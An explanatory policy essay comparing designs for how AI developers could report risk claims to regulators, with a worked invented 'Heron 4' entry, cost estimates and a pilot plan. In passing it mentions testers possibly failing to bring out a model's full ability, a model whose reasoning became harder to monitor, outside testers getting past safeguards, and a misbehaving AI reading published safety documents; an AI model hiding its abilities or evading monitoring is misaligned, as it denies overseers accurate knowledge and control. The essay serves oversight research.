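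When people disagree about whether to wait for better evidence, regulators can ask what each side would do at both ends of the plausible range. Suppose the true rate of a harm could be anywhere from 0.1% to 3%. If a safeguard is worthwhile even at 0.1%, the company has no good reason to wait for a more precise estimate before adopting it. If the release would be acceptable at 0.1% but not at 3%, better evidence could settle the matter, and a temporary limit makes sense. Someone who would refuse the release even at 0.1% has an objection that more testing can't resolve, and should argue for it directly.

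Before it sees any risk report, the regulator can also publish how much confidence it will require for each kind of harm and what will happen if a developer falls short. That would make it harder for either side to change the standard once it knows which model is being assessed.

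## What could a reporting rule contain, and what would each version cost?

To find out how well supported a risk claim is, a regulator could require developers to publish their evidence, justify their assumptions, label their confidence or give a probability interval, or it could have an outside reviewer judge the claim. Evidence and assumptions give experts the most to check, but they take a long time to read and are hard to compare. Labels and intervals are quick to compare, but developers can easily slant them. Outside review costs the most. A regulator can combine these designs, and most of them fit on one page per claim.

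### Evidence without a label

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for evidence over judgments about the risk that people lose control of AI. She works at METR but was writing for herself. She argues that companies' claims about this risk are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. Before anyone can write safety standards, she says, people need to know how large the risk is now, what each company does about it and how well that works. That would require companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence than they do today.

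Cotra also wants as much of that evidence as possible to be public, for three reasons. Companies could learn from one another in enough detail to copy what works, which they rarely do in private because sharing with competitors is socially and legally awkward. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast than company employees do, could help write the standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

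This argument is persuasive for readers who can assess the evidence themselves. A legislator can't form a view from a hundred pages of test results and will rely on whatever summary is available. Test results also leave out some of what the developer's staff know, such as that the testers ran out of time. Cotra asks only that people publish the basis for their conclusions, not that they withhold the conclusions, so her argument counts more against a label alone than against one with reasons.

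A rule could specify which evidence to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) offers a three-page template and a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. The checklist covers measures of uncertainty, results that would prove the developer's conclusion wrong, and notable disagreements about what the results mean. The criteria apply only to the reporting, so a developer could meet all of them while describing a bad test.

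Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used this checklist to grade three spring 2025 reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion partly or fully. No report met the other seven. No developer stated concretely what would overturn its conclusions.

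Omitted details can change what a score means. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a version of a virology test in which the model picks a single answer. SecureBio, which made the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. An error bar around the 59% would not have shown that o3 had improved on o1.

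### Assumptions and the choices behind them

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that developers state what their evidence depends on. The two worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, California. They list three assumptions behind any claim that tests show an existing model to be safe:

- The testers considered every relevant way the model could cause harm.
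- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real, dangerous ones.
- The testers brought out the model's full ability.

The proposal includes seven more assumptions for forecasts about future models, such as that warning signs will appear early enough for developers to act on them. Developers would publish their assumptions with a justification for each, unless publication was dangerous, and outside experts would review them. If a developer supplied no list, or the reviewers found its justifications inadequate, it would have to stop development.

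That last requirement is the contentious one. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the three assumptions when the danger is human misuse, because experts can try to anticipate what criminals would do. They see no clear way to show that testers have brought out the full ability of models that act on their own. Under their rule, developers could not continue with a high-risk model that acts on its own if the case for its safety depended on such tests. Someone who thinks the danger is grave enough may welcome this. A regulator that disagrees could still require the list but attach a milder consequence, such as limiting the model's release.

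A developer that writes its own list of assumptions can leave out the ones it can't defend. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) proposes that the AI Office write the list instead. The office would keep a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life at which developers make value judgments. Each developer would report what it chose at each point and why, but the office would not tell developers what to choose.

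In one of her examples, GPT-6 Astra sometimes refused to attempt a dangerous task during OpenAI's tests. OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Suppose a model completes 20 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 50. Its score is 70% if refusals count as successes, 20% if they count as failures, and 40% if the tester leaves them out. OpenAI's choice is the cautious one, but a reader could see a score of 70% from OpenAI and 20% from another company for identical models.

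Martino Lena's second example is harder to settle with better science. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor and released the model anyway, treating its alignment as the main safeguard. More testing could show how much harder monitoring had become, but someone would still have to decide how much added difficulty is acceptable.

With a common list, the AI Office could see which companies regularly choose differently from the rest and ask them why. The proposal's weakness is that any answer would comply, so a developer could write "we judged this acceptable" at every point.

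### Labels and intervals

Climate scientists and US intelligence analysts already use confidence labels with reasons. The main argument for them is that the people who know the evidence best have already formed a judgment, so writing it down takes little effort and saves every reader from working it out.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design but doesn't propose a scale. It sets out a standard from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy for models that companies use in-house. Developers would acknowledge their uncertainty and put bounds on it where they can, because the researchers consider false precision worse than admitted uncertainty. Developers would also present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain why they left out any evidence on the standard's list, so that readers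 can tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

Reviewers would learn more from a developer's reasons than from its stated confidence level, since a developer can write "moderate" beside every claim. A regulator could make this harder by tying each level to facts that reviewers can check. For example, it could reserve "high" for claims supported by two different kinds of evidence, at least one of them produced by outsiders. Reviewers would then argue about those facts instead of the choice of word, although developers would probably do the minimum needed to claim the level they want.

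Probability intervals appeal most to people who build quantitative risk models. The SaferAI researchers found in their work on cyberattacks that experts can see exactly where they disagree when they use specific numbers. A regulator can also compare an interval with a limit, which it can't do with a rating like "moderate".

Two developers' intervals are comparable only if they describe the same event. One might estimate the chance of an attack that kills 100 people within a year, and another the chance of one that kills 1,000 people over the model's lifetime. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the research organization GovAI in October 2026, finds that biological evaluations, which inform such estimates, are also hard to compare because developers use different methods, baselines and formats. Its nine recommendations include asking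 developers to report in a standard format how much their models help people with biological tasks, and to link each capability threshold to a named response. Some of the recommendations depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised code.

Developers can also manipulate the width of an interval. If nothing depends on the range, a developer can make it so wide, such as "between 0.001% and 20%", that it will hardly ever be wrong. If the regulator's decision depends on the top of the range, the developer has a reason to lower that number.

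### A reviewer's judgment

Support for outside review has grown in Britain. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the country's approach to AI safety, including the lack of safety evidence before release and the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims. AISI tests models only by agreement with their developers. The committee points out that this guarantees neither access before release nor any action when the government and the company disagree about a model's safety. It also wants the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable. An outside reviewer could judge the evidence and leave that decision to ministers.

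*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) accepts that outsiders can't confirm much without access to a company's models, but argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead because a false statement stays on the record. This seems too hopeful, since a developer that understates a rare risk will usually appear to have been right.

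Cotra's objection also applies to reviewers. If they visit a company and publish only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether they investigated properly. She concedes that reviewers can't publish everything. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, it described its methods but not the prompts it had used. Reviewers, like developers, still need to give reasons for their ratings.

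The table compares the designs:

| Design | Usefulness | Gaming | Burden | Comparability | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence, no label | High for experts, low for others | Leave out unwelcome tests | High | Low without a checklist | Difficult, because the details matter most |
| Assumptions with justifications | High, since they show where the argument could fail | List only the safe ones | Moderate | Good if the regulator writes the list | Some assumptions reveal weak spots |
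| Confidence label with reasons | Depends on the reasons | Pick a flattering level | Low | Easy to compare, but levels may differ in meaning | Easy for the label, harder for the reasons |
| Probability interval | High near a limit, if credible | Lower the top, or make it too wide to be wrong | Cheap to write, expensive to support | Good if everyone defines the harm alike | Easy |
| Outside reviewer | High with good access | Choose a lenient reviewer or restrict access | Highest | Good if the same reviewers cover several companies | Reviewers see secrets, and the public has to trust them |

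### One claim, written two ways

Heron 4 is an invented model. Its developer could report on biological misuse in either of these ways:

| | Specific entry | Vague entry |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | With its safeguards on, Heron 4 gives people without biology training little help in causing mass harm, compared with a search engine | Heron 4 does not pose an unacceptable biological risk |
| Estimate | About a 0.3% chance that it leads to an attack killing over 100 people within a year | Low |
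| Interval | 90% sure that the chance is between 0.02% and 1% | None |
| Evidence | On a harmless stand-in task, 9 of 60 volunteers succeeded with the model and 6 of 60 without it; outside testers got past the safeguards twice in 40 hours, and both gaps are now closed | Extensive testing found no significant increase in risk |
| Agreement among assessors | Five people gave separate estimates before any discussion: 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.8%; the highest came from an outsider | Our experts reviewed the findings |
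| Main assumptions | The stand-in task predicts success at the real one; the safeguards run wherever people use the model | Our safeguards work as intended |
| Untested routes | Trained biologists; groups working together; customers with looser safeguards | No test can cover everything |
| Confidence | Low: there was one small study, and the assessors disagreed | High |
| What would change the conclusion | A study showing that the model raises success by more than 10 percentage points; a public way around the safeguards that lasts over a week | We will continue to monitor |
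| Review date | March 1, 2027, or within 14 days of either event above | As appropriate |

Every factual statement in the vague entry could be true. The volunteers' success rate was 15% with the model and 10% without it, and a gap of that size could easily be luck, so "no significant increase" is accurate. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +17 percentage points, so the study can't rule out that the model raised the success rate from 10% to 27%.

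The regulator can also use the specific entry to decide what to ask for next. The developer says that a rise of more than 10 points would change its mind, but its study was too small to rule one out. If the difference stayed at 5 points, the developer would need about 670 volunteers instead of 120 to bring the top of the interval down to 10 points.

The 0.3% is the weakest part of the entry. It is the average of five people's guesses, and no study of volunteers can show how often real attacks would follow. Listing all five figures at least lets readers see that one assessor's estimate is eight times as large as each of two others.

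### What it would cost a smaller developer

Filling in the form takes fairly little staff time. If each entry takes 15 hours and a developer files 12 every quarter, the work comes to 720 hours a year, or about 40% of one person's time. That would be a noticeable burden for a company with 15 employees, but a negligible one for a company with thousands.

Charnock and colleagues did not estimate the costs of their proposal, but they expect most of them to come at the start, when a company inventories its internal models and sets up a process. For later reports, the company can draw on test results and safety documents it already has. A small developer may have few such documents, so its costs would fall less after the start.

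Studies cost far more than forms, but a reporting rule doesn't have to require them. A developer that has run no study can write "none" in the evidence row and "low" in the confidence row. How much a small company has to spend then depends more on how the regulator responds to low confidence than on the form.

Delaney and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the work of reporting. A developer could report only on its riskiest internal system, refer to recent test results that still hold, and write at length only when a model's abilities or risks have grown a lot. A routine quarterly report could mostly confirm the last one, but the developer would have 14 days to send an update when something undermines its argument for safety. Charnock and colleagues would also have developers report after significant changes, and at least every 90 days, but they warn that frequent changes could lead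 companies to rush.

The lightest proposal is the four disclosures that Charnock and colleagues would put first. A developer would report the worrying behaviors it watches for and how it would respond, the differences in ability between its internal and public models, the safeguards it uses in-house, and the share of changes to its training process that human experts review. None of these covers how confident the developer is that its safeguards work, so a regulator that wanted to know would have to add that requirement.

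Exempting small companies would be risky, because a small company can release a powerful model that anyone can download. California's law partly avoids this risk by covering any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whoever develops it, though it reserves its most demanding duties for large developers. A regulator could similarly require the confidence row for every model above a capability threshold and the full entry only from larger companies.

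### What the public would see

The row on untested routes is the most awkward to publish because a regulator needs it to judge the claim, but an attacker could use it to decide what to try. The developer could send the full row to the regulator and publish only the number of routes, with an outside reviewer's opinion of how much those routes matter.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend something similar for sensitive test details. The developer would leave them out of the public report, show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print a statement from that body. Delaney and colleagues would put everything about insider threats into a confidential annex, because a description of how a company watches its staff would help a dishonest employee. They also advise developers to consider whether a misbehaving AI system could read what they publish.

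Secrecy can also make developers more candid, and Charnock and colleagues think confidential reviews would make them less wary of scrutiny. But confidential reports don't provide Cotra's first two benefits, because other companies can't copy a method they never see and scientists outside the industry can't criticize it. For Heron 4, the claim, estimate, interval, assessors' figures, confidence level and review date could be public without helping an attacker much, and the study's results probably could be too.

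### How to judge a pilot

Biological misuse would be a sensible subject for a pilot, because a reporting checklist already exists. A few developers could submit entries like the one for Heron 4 alongside their usual reports for six months. The regulator should publish its tests of success before the pilot begins, because everyone involved will otherwise be tempted to say it worked.

The main test is whether readers understand the evidence better. Nobody knows the true risk of a real model, so the regulator could write reports on invented models, plant a serious flaw in each, and randomly assign readers to the usual format or the new one. If 20 of 50 readers found the flaw with the usual format and 35 of 50 found it with the new one, the improvement would be 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 49 points. That would be strong evidence that the new format helps.

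Confidence levels also have to mean the same thing to different people. A pilot could copy the procedure Reed and colleagues used. For most evaluations, two of them graded each criterion separately, then all three met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. They then sent their grades to the companies and considered any objections.

The regulator should record how often reviewers agreed before they met, and correct for luck. Suppose two reviewers rate 40 claims and give the same level to 30 of them. That is 75% agreement, which sounds good. But if each reviewer uses "moderate" 80% of the time and the other two levels 10% each, they would agree on 66% of claims by chance (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

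(0.75 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) ≈ 0.26

A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. A score of 0.26 means the reviewers agree mainly because they both often choose "moderate". The regulator should define the levels more clearly before requiring anyone to use them.

Developers will probably behave well in a pilot, when little depends on their answers. The regulator could therefore pay a few lawyers and former industry employees to write the most reassuring entries they can without lying, for invented models with known flaws. Companies would eventually find any trick that fools the readers in this test.

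Developers should log the hours they spend complying, and the regulator should log each question it asks and each decision it changes because of an entry. If there are none, the rule isn't worth even 720 hours a year.

The pilot could also test the label's effect by giving some readers the full entry, some the entry without the confidence row, and others only the claim and the label. If readers do just as well without the label, Cotra's view gains support and the regulator can drop that row. If readers who see only the label do worse than those who see only the evidence, the regulator should never let a developer publish the label alone.
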